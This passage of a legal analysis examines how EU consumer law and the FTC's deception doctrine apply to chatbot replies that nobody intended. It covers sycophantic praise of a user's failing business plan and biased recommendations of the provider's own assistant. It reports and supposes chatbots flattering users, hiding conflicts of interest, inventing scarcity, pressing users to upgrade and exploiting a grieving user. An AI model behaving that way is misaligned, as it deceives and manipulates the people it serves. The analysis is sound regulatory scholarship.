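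### How a practice becomes unfair

An authority can work through the directive from its most specific rules to its most general one. Annex I lists practices that are always unfair. A practice not on the list may still be unfair if it is misleading or aggressive. The general clause in Article 5 covers other conduct that falls short of professional diligence and distorts consumers' economic behavior.

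| Rule | What the authority must show | Whether intent matters |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist (Annex I) | The practice matches an entry; its effect is irrelevant | Only in the few entries that mention an intention or purpose |
| Misleading action (Article 6) | False information or a deceptive presentation on a listed subject, such as the price or a product's main features, that is likely to change a transactional decision | No |
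| Misleading omission (Article 7) | Missing or hidden information that consumers need, with the same likely effect | No |
| Aggressive practice (Articles 8 and 9) | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to impair free choice significantly and so change a decision | Not in general, but one factor is whether the trader exploits a misfortune it knows about |
| General clause (Article 5(2)) | A breach of professional diligence and an actual or likely material distortion | Not expressly, but the trader's care matters |

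The blacklist suggests that when the drafters wanted to require intent, they did so explicitly. The entry on bait-and-switch advertising covers a trader who advertises a bargain "with the intention of promoting a different product". The entry on false claims that a product cures illness does not require intent, and neither do the articles on misleading practices.

The rules on aggressive practices come closest to depending on the trader's state of mind. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. Suppose a widower tells a companion chatbot about his wife's death, and it urges him to upgrade so that they can keep talking. The model has processed what he said, but no employee knows about his loss, so it is unclear whether the trader is "aware" of it. Flattery rarely puts pressure on anyone, so these rules matter less for the woman with the DVD rental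 shop.

### Honest mistakes in the case law

In *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013), the Court of Justice held that a practice that meets the conditions for a misleading one is unfair, and that courts need not also ask whether the trader lacked professional diligence. The Austrian travel agency Team4 Travel had advertised ski holidays to British school groups in a brochure that described certain hotels as exclusive to Team4 on particular dates. Team4 had asked the hotels about other bookings, and they had promised it exclusivity by contract, but they had also given rooms to a competitor, CHS, which sued. The lower Austrian courts sided with Team4 because it had been careful.

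In *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13), from 2015, a Hungarian cable customer who wanted to leave asked which period his last invoice covered. The company gave him an end date that was a month too late. He timed his cancellation to that date, and the company billed him for the extra weeks. It argued that one clerical error affecting one customer was not a commercial practice. The Court disagreed, and found it irrelevant that the error was unintentional or that the customer could have worked out the right date himself.

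This ruling is the closest precedent for a chatbot's reply. A customer asked a question and got a wrong answer, although nobody had chosen to mislead him. If the company's chatbot had given the same wrong date, it would be hard to justify protecting the customer less, unless a program's answer is not the company's own act. The ruling also makes it harder for traders to rely on the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. The notice may affect whether an average consumer is misled, but a trader cannot defend itself just by saying that the user could have checked.

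Both rulings concern misleading statements about what the trader was selling. They do not establish that care is irrelevant under the general clause, and they do not cover every false or flattering sentence a trader's software produces.

### The case for requiring intent

A provider's best textual argument comes from Article 2(e), which defines material distortion as "using a commercial practice to appreciably impair" a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that the consumer makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. In ordinary English, using something to achieve a result implies a purpose, and nobody at the provider used the chatbot's flattery to achieve anything.

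The German version suggests purpose as strongly as the English, but the French refers only to using a practice that appreciably impairs the consumer's ability. All language versions have equal authority, so a court could not rely on the English wording alone. Article 11 is clearer evidence against an intent test. It allows authorities and courts to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence, which would make little sense if unfairness itself depended on intention.

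The requirement of professional diligence is a more serious obstacle to treating the directive as a test of effects alone. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that field, in line with honest practice and good faith. This standard resembles negligence, except that it is objective and an authority need not find a careless employee. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, which does not bind courts, the European Commission advised traders to take appropriate measures to keep their interface design from distorting consumers' decisions.

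A chatbot provider that never tests for flattery would struggle to meet that standard today, because OpenAI's public withdrawal of its update in April 2025 made the risk well known. A provider that tests each version, trains against flattery and withdraws bad updates probably meets it, even if some replies still flatter. The outcome for an unintended reply under the general clause therefore depends largely on what the provider did before and after launch. The same precautions are no defense for a misleading reply, as *CHS* shows.

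### Whether a reply is a commercial practice

The directive covers only conduct by a trader that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". A reply that recommends the provider's own assistant promotes a product, whether or not anyone intended it to. The praise for the DVD rental shop is part of the product that the provider supplies, rather than a promotion.

The provider could argue that how it sells a product is different from what the product contains. A travel guide that praises a terrible restaurant is a poor guide, but the publisher has not thereby misled anyone about the guide. The Court drew a similar line in *RLvS* (C-391/12), a 2013 case about a free German newspaper that had published sponsored articles. It held that the directive did not apply to the publisher, because the articles promoted other companies' products and were unlikely to affect whether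 people picked up the paper.

A chatbot's reply is harder to separate from the sale than a newspaper article is. The woman's conversation both delivers the service and persuades her to pay for more of it. The practice in *UPC* was also an answer to an individual customer during the contract. Evidence that the provider earns more from users whom the chatbot flatters would make the connection even stronger, although the directive does not require it.

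A court could accept this argument for replies that come just before a request for payment but reject it for praise in an ordinary conversation months later, which would leave much everyday flattery outside the directive. An authority might do better to target what the provider tells customers about the chatbot. If the provider advertises honest advice and its chatbot praises most hopeless plans, the advertisement misleads consumers about the product's main features. Nobody then has to decide whether each reply is a commercial practice.

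### Continuing to chat as a transactional decision

The directive protects transactional decisions, and the Court interprets that term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12), about a supermarket's advertisement for a cheap laptop, it included the decision to enter the shop as well as the decision to buy. The Commission's 2021 guidance also included the decision to continue using a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. By the same reasoning, continuing to chat is a transactional decision, even if the user never pays.

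After the chatbot's praise, the woman keeps chatting, buys the paid tier, and may put her savings into the DVD rental shop. The purchase clearly counts as a decision under the directive, and on the Commission's view so does the chatting. The investment is the most harmful of the three but the hardest to bring under the directive, because the distortion has to concern the trader's product, and the shop is not the provider's product.

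She may not even be a consumer. In *Benincasa* (C-269/95), a 1997 case about which country's courts had jurisdiction, the Court held that someone who signs a contract to start a future business is not acting as a consumer. The provider could argue that the same applies to a subscription bought to plan a shop. But under a 2023 ruling on unfair contract terms (C-570/21), people with mixed purposes remain consumers if the business purpose does not predominate. A woman who mostly asks her chatbot about recipes and holidays would therefore have a better claim to consumer status than one who subscribed for the shop alone.

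An authority must also show that the practice is likely to change the decision. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and OpenAI's trial suggest different answers on whether flattery keeps users. Better evidence would be the provider's own figures, such as how many users subscribe after talking to a version that praises their plans and how many after talking to one that doesn't.

### The average consumer after *Compass Banca*

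An authority judges these effects by reference to the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024), an Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The Italian competition authority considered this aggressive, partly because the joint offer could make people think they needed the insurance to get the loan. The Court kept the traditional definition of the average consumer but accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair a person's decisions. It also held that offering the two products together was not always unfair, and that an authority has to show that the bias was likely to distort decisions in the particular case.

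*Compass Banca* helps an authority that has evidence about flattery. Without the ruling, a provider could argue that a circumspect person never believes a chatbot's compliments. Shi and colleagues found that many users miss excessive praise. But users who fail to notice flattery do not necessarily act on it, and an authority still needs evidence that they do.

The average-consumer test is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because it was built for advertising that gives many people the same message, while a chatbot responds to what one person has just said. The directive has a stricter standard for practices that affect a clearly identifiable vulnerable group, but the reasons it lists for vulnerability are infirmity, age and credulity, which leaves out a user who is merely lonely or under financial pressure. A court could ask how an average person would respond in the same conversation, which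 would at least take the personal details into account.

### What this means for the two replies

The biased reply is the easier case. The man asks for the best assistant and receives what looks like a neutral comparison. Most people would want to know before choosing that the recommended assistant comes from the company answering them. Leaving that out can be a misleading omission, and if the comparison is false, the reply is probably also a misleading action. It does not matter whether the provider took care, and after *UPC* one reply to one person can be enough.

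The provider can reply that the connection may be obvious from the context, for example because the chatbot and the recommended assistant share a name. It can also reply that Article 7 requires traders to disclose the "commercial intent" of a practice, and that nobody had such an intent here because the recommendation came from the training text. The second reply has some force against the duty to disclose commercial intent, but none against the separate ban on omitting information that consumers need.

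The rules on misleading practices fit the sycophantic reply poorly. "Bold and well thought out" is an opinion about the woman's plan, whereas Article 6 covers information about products, prices and traders. That leaves the general clause, under which an authority must show a lack of professional diligence as well as a likely distortion. Liability under the UCPD is therefore close to strict for the biased reply and closer to negligence for the sycophantic one.

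### The DeepSeek case

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has dealt with chatbot output that nobody intended. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek over hallucinations, the false or invented statements that language models sometimes produce. The authority suspected that DeepSeek had failed to warn users of this risk clearly, immediately and intelligibly. Users saw only a brief note in English below the chat window, which said that the text was AI-generated and for reference.

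DeepSeek offered to make its warnings clearer and provide them in Italian. About half a year after opening the case, the authority made these commitments binding and closed it without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law.

The authority treated the DeepSeek chatbot's tendency to invent facts as a feature of the product that consumers should know about before relying on it, rather than accusing the company of misleading someone each time it happened. This approach avoids the question of intent and the dispute over whether each reply is a commercial practice. An authority could treat flattery the same way and require a warning that the chatbot tends to agree with its users.

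A warning is a weaker remedy than changing the model. The woman learns from it that praise is unreliable in general, but not that this plan loses money every month. The case is also a weak precedent, because a company that accepts commitments has no reason to challenge the authority's theory in court.

### The proposed replacement

The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would replace the UCPD with a regulation. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the UCPD as a general safety net that predates the attention economy and personalized services. The proposal keeps the substance of the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist, so *CHS* and *UPC* should remain good guides to those rules. A regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, which the Commission needs in order to investigate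 some cross-border cases itself.

The larger change is a new chapter on digital fairness. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from designing, organizing or operating online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Most of this prohibition comes from Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface. A trader's size would matter only for penalties, according to Dolejš's Czech overview of the proposal, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Providers of standalone chatbots, whom the DSA's ban does not cover, would therefore have to comply.

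Because of the words "likely to", an authority could test a chatbot with hundreds of hopeless business plans and use the results as evidence, without finding customers whose decisions had changed. It would still have to show why the chatbot's praise was likely to affect what people buy or use, and Article 10(1) does not settle what to compare the chatbot with.

Under the UCPD's general clause, a careful provider can defend itself by pointing to its tests. Article 10(1) has no diligence condition, and Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the new chapter's obligations unfair in itself. If a chatbot's stable tendency to flatter counts as a way of operating an interface, sycophantic replies would be judged by their effect rather than under a rule resembling negligence. This would be the proposal's most important consequence for unintended replies, though, as under the DSA, parties could dispute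 whether "interface" covers a chatbot's words.

Article 3(3) would write the Commission's view of continued use into law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as one of several clarifications that make existing interpretations easier to find. Keeping someone in a conversation could then count as an economic effect even if the chatbot is free. But a quarrel between a man and his sister would probably remain outside the law, because the proposal's new rules apply only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C [business-to-consumer] commercial practices", according to the memorandum.

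In its policy brief, the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, had asked for a wider definition of "digital commercial practices" that would include all the influences, designs and interactions people meet online. That would have removed much of the doubt about flattery, but it would also have extended consumer law to nearly everything a chatbot writes, including advice unrelated to a sale.

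The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Article 5(3) adds misfortunes and circumstances serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues approve, because vulnerability can result from a person's situation rather than from belonging to a group. A grieving user would have a stronger claim than under the UCPD. Someone who is only tired or a little lonely might not, since the circumstance has to be serious.

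The DFA might also narrow the DSA's ban. According to the memorandum, references to the UCPD in other EU laws would become references to the DFA. The exclusion in Article 25(2) of the DSA would then cover practices that fall under the DFA, which now include manipulative interfaces generally. Little of the DSA's ban would remain for consumers unless lawmakers rewrite the exclusion.

### Whether the new blacklist fits a conversation

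Dolejš reports that ten of the 62 entries on the proposed blacklist are dark patterns. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) revealed the plan two days before publication, and Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists all ten patterns in the leaked draft. The right-hand column below gives an invented chatbot version of each.

| Pattern in the leaked draft | What a chatbot might do |
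|---|---|
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | Ask one more question each time the user tries to cancel |
| Hiding prices or renewal terms | Leave out automatic renewal when the user asks what the paid tier costs |
| Wrongly suggesting that there is no alternative | Call the provider's assistant the only serious option |
| Making false or unfounded claims about availability or popularity | Invent a shortage of a product |
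| Repeating scarcity warnings during checkout | Mention low stock whenever the user hesitates to pay |
| Preselecting extra products or quantities | Add a warranty to the order unasked |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | Tell the user that declining the paid tier would be a mistake |
| Constantly pressing people to change a choice they have made | Return to the paid tier after the user has declined it |
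| Using confusing double negatives | Ask whether the user would rather not refuse renewal |
| Sending notifications that falsely imply someone has contacted the user | Announce that "someone" misses the user |

All ten can occur in a conversation, and a model can produce most of them without being instructed to. If a shop's chatbot invents a shortage because such phrases are common in its training text, it gives customers the same false reason to hurry as a programmed countdown would. Blacklisted practices are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority would not need to show that the claim led anyone to buy something. It ordinarily would not need to show intent either, unless the final wording of an entry requires it.

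But the blacklist is about selling. The biased reply matches an entry if it makes an unfounded claim about the assistant's popularity or denies that alternatives exist, but not if it only gives one-sided reasons. Neither praise for a hopeless business plan nor an unprompted question about someone's medicines matches any of the ten entries.

Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add to or change the list of dark patterns through delegated acts, which do not require a new law. It could, for instance, blacklist undisclosed recommendations of a provider's own products. Sibony and colleagues support the mechanism but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not only the digital part. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a constitutional objection, because only the legislature may decide the essential elements of an EU law, and an outright ban might count as essential.

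### Chatbots as companions and shopping agents

Punto Informatico also reported that the leaked draft had rules for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. In the published text, such chatbots are most likely to fall under Article 17, on addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the article includes "certain AI interactions", along with autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, among the features that can encourage compulsive use. It mainly requires an off switch. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that the stricter rule against features that create emotional dependence is in the proposed KIDS Act, which protects minors.

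An off switch works better for autoplay than for flattery. Autoplay is a separate function that a company can disconnect, whereas a model's warmth may run through all its replies. A provider could use the system prompt to offer a plainer style, but that would not necessarily remove a tendency acquired in training. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, also fears that companies will cite the off switch as a defense, even though an addictive feature might already be manipulative under the general rules. The Act should rule out that defense, since a user who leaves flattery on has not agreed to bad advice.

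The published rules on shopping agents are much more specific. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, describes Article 26. This provision would apply to companies that offer consumers an "automated system", meaning software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some or none. Dolejš notes that Article 26 would still apply if the user approves each purchase, and that the definition may include simple rule-based tools.

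Article 26(4)(b) requires the agent to disclose when its provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has any conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must also ask the consumer to confirm, whatever level of autonomy the consumer chose. An authority applying this rule would only have to find the payment or the conflict. It would not have to prove that the agent's recommendation was biased or that anyone wanted it to be.

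This would be a practical answer to biased replies, because a company's financial interests are much easier to establish than the reasons for a model's output. But it would only sometimes help the man who wants an AI assistant, because a chatbot that merely recommends products is not an automated system in this sense. If the chatbot can also take out a subscription for him, Article 26 applies, and recommending the provider's own assistant looks like a clear conflict of interest. The provider could object that the clause refers to a conflict involving a merchant, and that here the provider is the merchant. That would be an odd reason to excuse it, since its interest in the sale is even more direct. Lawmakers could settle the point by naming the provider's own products in the clause.

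### Criticism and next steps

According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others opposed a new law before the Commission published it, arguing that existing EU law already addresses these harms. Their argument has some support in the case of the biased reply, which the UCPD's rules on misleading practices probably cover now. It is less convincing for sycophantic replies from standalone chatbots, because under the present rules an authority must prove a lack of diligence and overcome doubts about whether the reply is a commercial practice.

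Consumer and digital rights groups wanted the general rules to require more of companies. The European consumer organization BEUC supports the proposal (*EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*). Earlier, BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had asked lawmakers to make fairness by design part of professional diligence and to update the "average consumer" benchmark to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online. EDRi (2026) had asked in a position paper that diligence cover foreseeable effects on attention and wellbeing, and that companies keep design logs and run fairness tests. Covering foreseeable effects would help with unintended replies, because a provider could no longer answer that it had not aimed at an effect it should have expected. Logs and tests would also give an authority evidence to examine when no document records a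 decision to flatter users.

Domínguez de Olazábal welcomes the outright bans but objects that the proposal still leaves people to protect themselves. The Commission had considered switching off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features. That figure is weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants, but the Commission did choose a weaker remedy than most of those supporters wanted.

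The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions. They may change any of these provisions, and the regulation would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

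## Deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act

US federal law has no general ban on manipulative interfaces like the one in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act. The FTC relies instead on Section 5, which has prohibited deceptive practices since 1938. The test for deception does not depend on what a company intended, so it can in principle apply to a reply that nobody planned. But in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy for AI companies under which much depends on whether the company chose the aim its model pursues.

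### The three elements

The FTC still applies the test in its 1983 policy statement on deception, which has three elements:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in some other practice.
2. This is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's conduct or decisions about a product or service.

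The FTC needs to show only that a practice would mislead a significant minority of reasonable people. As the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, it does not have to show that the company actually deceived a particular consumer.

None of the elements concerns the company's state of mind. In *FTC v. Bay Area Business Council* (2005), telemarketers offered people with poor credit what sounded like a credit card, but the card came with no credit. The appeals court did not require proof that the sellers meant to deceive anyone. Kraft truthfully advertised that each of its cheese slices was made from five ounces of milk, but the ads implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, and processing removed about 30% of it. The FTC ruled against Kraft in 1991 without having to prove that the company intended the false message. An appeals court also held in 1977, in a case about Chrysler's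 fuel economy claims, that good faith is no defense.

Intent can still make a case easier to prove. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the agency may presume an implied claim is material if the company intended to make it. If the claim was unintended, the FTC needs evidence that it matters to consumers, unless it concerns a central matter such as performance, health or safety.

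### When the reply itself misleads

If a chatbot's reply counts as its provider's own statement, the biased reply meets all three elements fairly easily. As under the UCPD, it misleads by leaving out who makes the recommended assistant, which matters to the man's choice. In 2017 the FTC took action over a similar omission against two brothers who sold trampolines and ran review websites that looked independent but recommended their own brands. The brothers knew whose trampolines they were praising, but the legal test did not depend on that knowledge, so it should not matter that a chatbot picked up its preference from its training text. The provider's best defense is again that users already know who makes the recommended assistant.

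The sycophantic reply is harder to call deceptive because "bold and well thought out" is an opinion. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC generally does not challenge opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. The exceptions are opinions that the speaker does not honestly hold, that misrepresent their basis or the speaker's qualifications, or that people reasonably take as statements of fact.

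It is hard to test whether the praise is honest, because nobody at the provider has an opinion about the DVD rental shop and it is doubtful that a model holds opinions at all. The basis of the praise is easier to examine. The woman typed in her rent and expected sales, so "well thought out" suggests that the chatbot took those figures into account. An investigator could submit the same plan many times, sometimes as the user's own and sometimes as a competitor's. If the chatbot usually praises the user's plan and warns against the competitor's, the praise depends on who owns the plan, which would be good evidence that the reply misrepresents its basis, regardless of anyone's intent.

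Materiality is another obstacle because, as under the UCPD, the deception must be likely to affect a decision about a product. Her purchase of the paid tier is such a decision, but her investment in the shop hardly is. The FTC would therefore do best to show that praise makes people more likely to subscribe.

### When the advertising misleads

A case about the provider's advertising avoids several of these problems. If the provider promises "frank feedback on your business plan" and its chatbot praises most of the hopeless plans users submit, the advertisement is the false statement, and the replies are only evidence that it is false. The FTC does not have to decide whether praise is an opinion or whose statement a reply is. It can also presume materiality, because the claim is about how well the product performs.

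Companies must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. A provider that has never measured how often its chatbot flatters people has no reasonable basis for promising frank replies.

Most of the FTC's AI cases have followed this pattern. DoNotPay sold a chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but in a test on general text it was right only 53% of the time. The company said the tool was trained on a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the model behind it was trained or fine-tuned mainly to classify academic writing (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). Other cases concerned claims that scanners could detect weapons and that software would earn its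 buyers a large income.

The closest case to an unintended reply involved IntelliVision, which advertised face recognition free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence to say so. The FTC did not have to claim that anyone at IntelliVision wanted the software to work worse for some groups. A provider that advertises "unbiased recommendations" without checking whether its chatbot favors the provider's own products is in much the same position. But these cases ended in settlements, so no court has tested the FTC's reasoning in them, and none involved flattery or biased advice from a chatbot.

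Whether advertising supports such a case depends on its wording. Puffery does not count as deception. It covers boasts so vague or exaggerated that ordinary people do not take them seriously, such as "the world's most brilliant assistant". A promise that the assistant "tells you when your plan loses money" is not puffery, because anyone can check it. Many real slogans fall between these two examples. Sayyed considers "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion" puffery. "Accurate", which Anthropic has used of its Claude models, is harder to dismiss as puffery, because researchers routinely measure accuracy on factual questions.

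An advertisement can also imply a promise. If the implication is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, as in *Kraft*, the FTC can rely on its own reading. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, usually a survey. ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it said made plastic biodegradable, and surveys showed that many people expected such plastic to decompose within a few years. An appeals court accepted the surveys in 2017.

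The same method would work for a chatbot. Suppose researchers show one group an advertisement for a "thinking partner", and 38% say it promises criticism of weak ideas. In a second group, which sees a neutral advertisement, 12% say so. The slogan accounts for the difference of 26 percentage points. In a 1973 case about Firestone tires, an appeals court indicated that misleading 10% or 15% of buyers could be enough for an advertisement to be deceptive. A survey like this would therefore help show that some consumers take the vague slogan as a specific promise, which flattering replies can break.

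### The FTC's changing approach to AI

In "The Luring Test", a May 2023 post on the FTC's business blog, staff attorney Michael Atleson warned companies against using generative AI in ways that, "deliberately or not", steer people unfairly or deceptively into harmful decisions about matters such as money, health and work. He added that people should know if a chatbot's reply directs them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The phrase "deliberately or not" covers unintended replies. But the post was staff guidance, written under different FTC leadership, and does not bind the agency. The warning about commercial relationships also does not clearly cover a bias that came only from training text.

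The agency has since become more cautious about AI tools. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. The original complaint had treated the tool as unlawful because of what users might do with it. As DiResta recounts, the FTC concluded that the complaint described no violation of Section 5, partly because it did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing. This reasoning is little help to the provider of a flattering chatbot, because the chatbot misleads the provider's own customer rather than producing text that the customer might use to mislead others.

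### The July 2026 proposal

The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* in the Federal Register on 7 July 2026 (91 FR 41638). President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners approved publication by two votes to none, and the public could comment until 31 July (FTC (2026)). The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads Section 5 and would not bind courts.

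The argument starts from the premise that AI companies have promised, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for the "best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Consumers rely on this promise, and the FTC cites a report that they accept an AI system's output without checking it more than 90% of the time. A company that steers its system toward other objectives, which users neither requested nor would reasonably expect, therefore probably deceives them. It can avoid this by disclosing the objective. Steering here means training or configuring a model to pursue an aim that its users have not been told about.

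On materiality, Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports concerns that people might pay for a service that does not behave as advertised, or rely on worse answers because of a developer's "hidden agenda". Both concerns would apply to a chatbot that secretly favors its provider's products, although the FTC's examples are mostly ideological. One example is a developer that trains a model to distort facts in order to correct "historical injustices".

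The FTC does not treat every inaccuracy as deception. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* notes that, under the proposal, systems may balance accuracy against goals such as brevity and clarity, and users may ask for fiction. Footnote 46 distinguishes steering by design from hallucinations caused by technical limits. The FTC does not consider these hallucinations a Section 5 problem in themselves, but a company can still deceive people by understating how often they occur.

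Disclosure has to change what users expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that neither a sentence buried in the terms of service nor a single notice that later advertising contradicts would be enough. For a biased reply, the provider could add "we make this assistant" to each recommendation of its own product, which would cure the omission even if the bias were accidental. Flattery is harder to disclose because a provider cannot announce an aim it does not have, and a general warning, like the one in the DeepSeek case, does little to help a user judge praise for a particular plan.

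### Irrelevant motive, necessary choice

The FTC says that a company's motive is irrelevant, citing *Bay Area* and *Kraft*. A company that distorts replies to comply with a state law can be as liable as one that does so for profit. But the proposal is mainly about what companies do on purpose. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, quotes the proposal's concern with designing a system to "intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". Arnold & Porter also reads the proposal as targeting intentional steering by design.

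These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can decide to make its chatbot favor certain answers without wanting to deceive anyone. Under the proposal, that decision counts regardless of the company's reason for it.

The requirement of a choice comes from the promise that the FTC has attributed to AI companies, not from the law of deception. That supposed promise is about what the systems aim to do, so it is false only if their aim is different. If a company promises a result, such as accurate answers or frank feedback, the statement is false whenever the chatbot fails to deliver it, as Workado's claim was. A provider that promises to try to be frank and does try has kept its promise even if the chatbot still flatters. For unintended replies, the wording of the promise therefore matters more than the provider's intent.

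### Flattery between steering and error

Flattery does not fall clearly on either side of the distinction in footnote 46, because a provider's training choice can produce it without the provider intending it. Its classification depends on what the provider did.

| How the flattery arises | Is it steering under the proposal? |
|---|---|
| The provider rewards praise because flattered users buy subscriptions | Yes, unless it clearly discloses this |
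| The provider finds the flattery in tests and keeps it because users come back more often | Probably, because it now accepts worse replies for the sake of another goal |
| The provider rewards thumbs-up ratings as a sign of helpfulness and never notices the flattery | Unclear |
| The provider trains against flattery but cannot remove all of it | Probably not, because what remains resembles a technical limit |

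When it launched, OpenAI's April 2025 update was closest to the third case. An FTC lawyer could argue that OpenAI chose to reward approval, which is a different objective from accuracy and one that users did not expect. OpenAI could answer that it used approval to measure whether replies were helpful, which is what users wanted, and that it did not intentionally make any reply worse. Under the proposal's wording, OpenAI has the better argument. The FTC would have had the better argument if OpenAI had discovered the problem and kept the update because people liked it.

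This creates a bad incentive, because a provider that tests for flattery and finds it is worse off than one that never tests. The implied promise can remove that incentive. A company that skips a cheap, well-known test for flattery is hardly aiming for the best output its resources allow, so it breaks the promise even if it does not steer the model. The FTC could say this in the final version of its policy, which would bring the policy closer to a negligence rule for chatbots.

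ZwillGen disputes that design choices and technical limits can be separated at all. Developers decide how readily a model produces a guess instead of "I don't know," so even the rate of hallucinations depends partly on design. This is right, but the distinction is still useful. A car's braking distance depends on physics and engineering, yet people can tell a careful manufacturer from one that fitted cheap brakes. Because design plays a part, a provider should not escape scrutiny just by calling flattery a technical limit. It should have to show what it tried and what it would have had to give up to reduce the flattery further.

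ZwillGen also points out that correcting a model can look like steering. If users prefer validation and a developer trains the model to resist giving it, the developer has arguably overridden what users want. But someone who asks whether a business plan is sound has requested an assessment, even if they hope for praise, and a franker model serves that request better. The objection has more force when a user asks only for encouragement, because encouragement is then the user's objective and not the provider's.

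The distinction is clearer for biased replies. A provider is steering if it adds "recommend our own assistant" to the system prompt and tells nobody. If the preference comes from training text that nobody selected for that purpose, the proposal would not treat it as steering, because the provider made no such choice. The man gets the same reply either way. He would do better under ordinary deception law, which can treat the missing disclosure as misleading in itself.

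### Objections to the implied promise

Sayyed supports much of the proposal, including its rule on disclosure and its view that motive is irrelevant. He would keep and expand footnote 46. His main objection is that the FTC assumes an industry-wide promise when it should prove one. The agency inferred that promise by combining slogans from different companies, many of them puffery. He argues that under its own 1983 statement, the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence for each company and each claim.

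He also denies that the figure of more than 90% fills this gap. People's failure to check replies shows that they rely on them, but not what they think the model was trained to do, since they may well expect a system that balances accuracy with safety, legality and tone. This criticism is convincing. To show that flattery breaks an implied promise, the FTC would need to ask people whether they expect a chatbot to criticize a bad plan, and no such survey supports the proposal.

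Sayyed argues, less persuasively, that competition can discipline many AI services because they are cheap, regularly used and easy to compare. He concedes that some replies are harder to evaluate than others. Flattery is a good example, since many of Shi and colleagues' participants missed it. The woman with the DVD rental shop has no neutral reply to compare with the one she received.

Sayyed's other main criticism is that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Most of the FTC's examples of bad steering involve left-wing aims, while footnote 40 exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect. He would apply one rule to every undisclosed objective, if the FTC can prove that consumers expected something else and that the difference matters to them. Such a rule would clearly cover a chatbot whose provider has secretly told it to promote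 the provider's products, so it would protect consumers better here than a rule written around ideology.

In *Public Comment re* (2026), Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute ask how the FTC would tell "mistake" from "willful manipulation". A single reply rarely shows what caused it, and a company's internal records may contain little about flattery that nobody planned. If the FTC looks only for deliberate steering, this difficulty protects providers whose chatbots mislead people by accident. The difficulty hardly matters in a case about an advertised result, because the agency can test whether the chatbot delivers that result.

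ZwillGen recommends that the FTC keep to such cases, asking what a company claims about its system and whether it can support the claim. This would cover unintended flattery when the provider has promised something specific, but a provider could avoid liability by making no specific promises. A slogan such as "Your everyday companion" doesn't promise frank answers, yet people may ask the companion about their savings. The FTC's theory of implied promises would close this gap if the agency could prove that consumers understand such marketing as a promise.

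### The First Amendment

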